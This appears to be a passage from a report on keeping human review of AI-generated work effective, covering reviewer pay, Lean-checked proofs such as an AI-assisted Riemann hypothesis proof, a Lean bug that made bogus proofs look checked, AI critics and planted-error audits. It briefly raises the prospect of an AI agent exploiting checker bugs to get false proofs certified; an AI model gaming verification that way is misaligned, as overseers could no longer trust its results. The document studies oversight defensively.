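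Hourly pay removes this incentive only if the schedule leaves enough time. A reviewer paid by the hour with a quota of 80 records a day is under much the same pressure as one paid per record. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations test whether their reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently, rather than treating a reviewer's presence as proof of control. Time is the easiest of these to test. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read 50 transcripts a week. At that rate, the review would take 100 weeks. Staff could work faster in an emergency, but would give each transcript less attention.

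An organisation could also pay reviewers a bonus for each planted error they catch. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rates, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce misses of rare targets in laboratory searches. But a bonus for catches alone would encourage reviewers to change anything that looked slightly doubtful, so the scheme should deduct something for changes to text that was already correct. Small samples would also make the scheme unfair. Of two reviewers who both catch 80% of errors on average, one could easily catch 14 out of 20 and the other 18.

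None of the studies of indexers, volunteers or translators compared pay schemes, so it is unclear how strongly reviewers would respond to one.

### Checking the statement instead of the proof

Reviewers can also leave the detailed checking to a computer. When a proof is in a formal language such as Lean, people need to check only that it proves the right theorem.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the AI model Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) gives its length as 17,374,215 lines. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read it. But because it is written in Lean, nobody had to, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann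 Hypothesis* (2026) explains, they checked four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had vetted it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison programs.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

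Only the first of these depended on people understanding the mathematics, and even that can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ + bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* if *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so people would discover the mistake. An accidentally easy statement would be more dangerous, because a computer could correctly certify a proof of it.

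People also have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume the theorem was included.

Checking the statement is also a lot of work when its definitions are long, and if AI wrote them, the reviewer is again reading a long machine draft. The company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

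The checking software can have faults too. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked. The bug affected versions up to 4.33.1, the version used to compile the Riemann proof, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The additional checkers were important partly because separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that one of them has itself been proved consistent. When writing *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs unprompted.

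This approach works only when people can state exactly what they want. A programmer can specify that a function must return a sorted list, but nobody can write a formal statement that a translation is faithful or that a book has the right subject headings. The approach also reduces the need for skill at finding errors without preserving that skill, since a mathematician who checks only statements gets no practice at finding gaps in proofs.

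### AI critics

A second AI can look for errors in the draft where no formal check is possible. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so using several was much better than relying on one.

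All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A person using a critic should therefore look especially for what is missing, for example by listing what a methods section ought to contain before reading it.

Reviewers must also judge whether each of the critic's objections is right. Litvak did not count false alarms, which largely determine how useful a critic is. If the systems had raised 500 objections to find those 93 errors, a reviewer would have to read more than five for each real error, and might introduce mistakes by accepting wrong ones.

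A critic's detection rate also doesn't measure how many errors the critic and the reviewer would catch together. In Sarti and colleagues' 2025 experiment, translators corrected only 60% of the planted errors even when the software had highlighted all of them. If reviewers acted on the critics' 93 correct objections at the same rate, they would fix about 56 errors. They would probably do better, because a written objection can explain what is wrong, but Litvak tested the critics without human reviewers.

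### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they do what they are meant to do, starting with the strongest.

| Measure | Best evidence | Status in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proofs | Several independent checkers accepted the Riemann proof | In use, mainly in mathematics |
| Planted errors | Four years of airport records, supported by covert tests | Tested on automated monitors, with no published test of the people behind them |
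| Random blind audits | Standard sampling theory and the MEDLINE audit | Proposed |
| AI critics | 93 of 100 planted errors caught, false alarms unknown | In use, with little evidence on how people respond to them |
| Regular unaided work | Studies of pilots, with mixed results | Untested |
| Paying for checking | Laboratory rewards and arithmetic | Untested |

Planted errors rank second as a way to measure how well reviewers detect errors. They would rank lower as a way to improve detection, because the evidence for that comes mainly from students looking for letters. Regular unaided work is the only measure aimed directly at preserving skill, and nobody has tested it on reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, rather than studies of daily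 practice.

A company with 30 reviewers could test fairly cheaply whether regular unaided work keeps them competent. A randomly chosen 15 would work without the machine one day in ten, and the company would plant two errors a day in the drafts that each of the 30 reviewed. Each group's drafts would contain more than 500 planted errors a month, enough to detect a ten-point difference between the groups' detection rates. The trial would need to run for at least a year, since skills may fade slowly.
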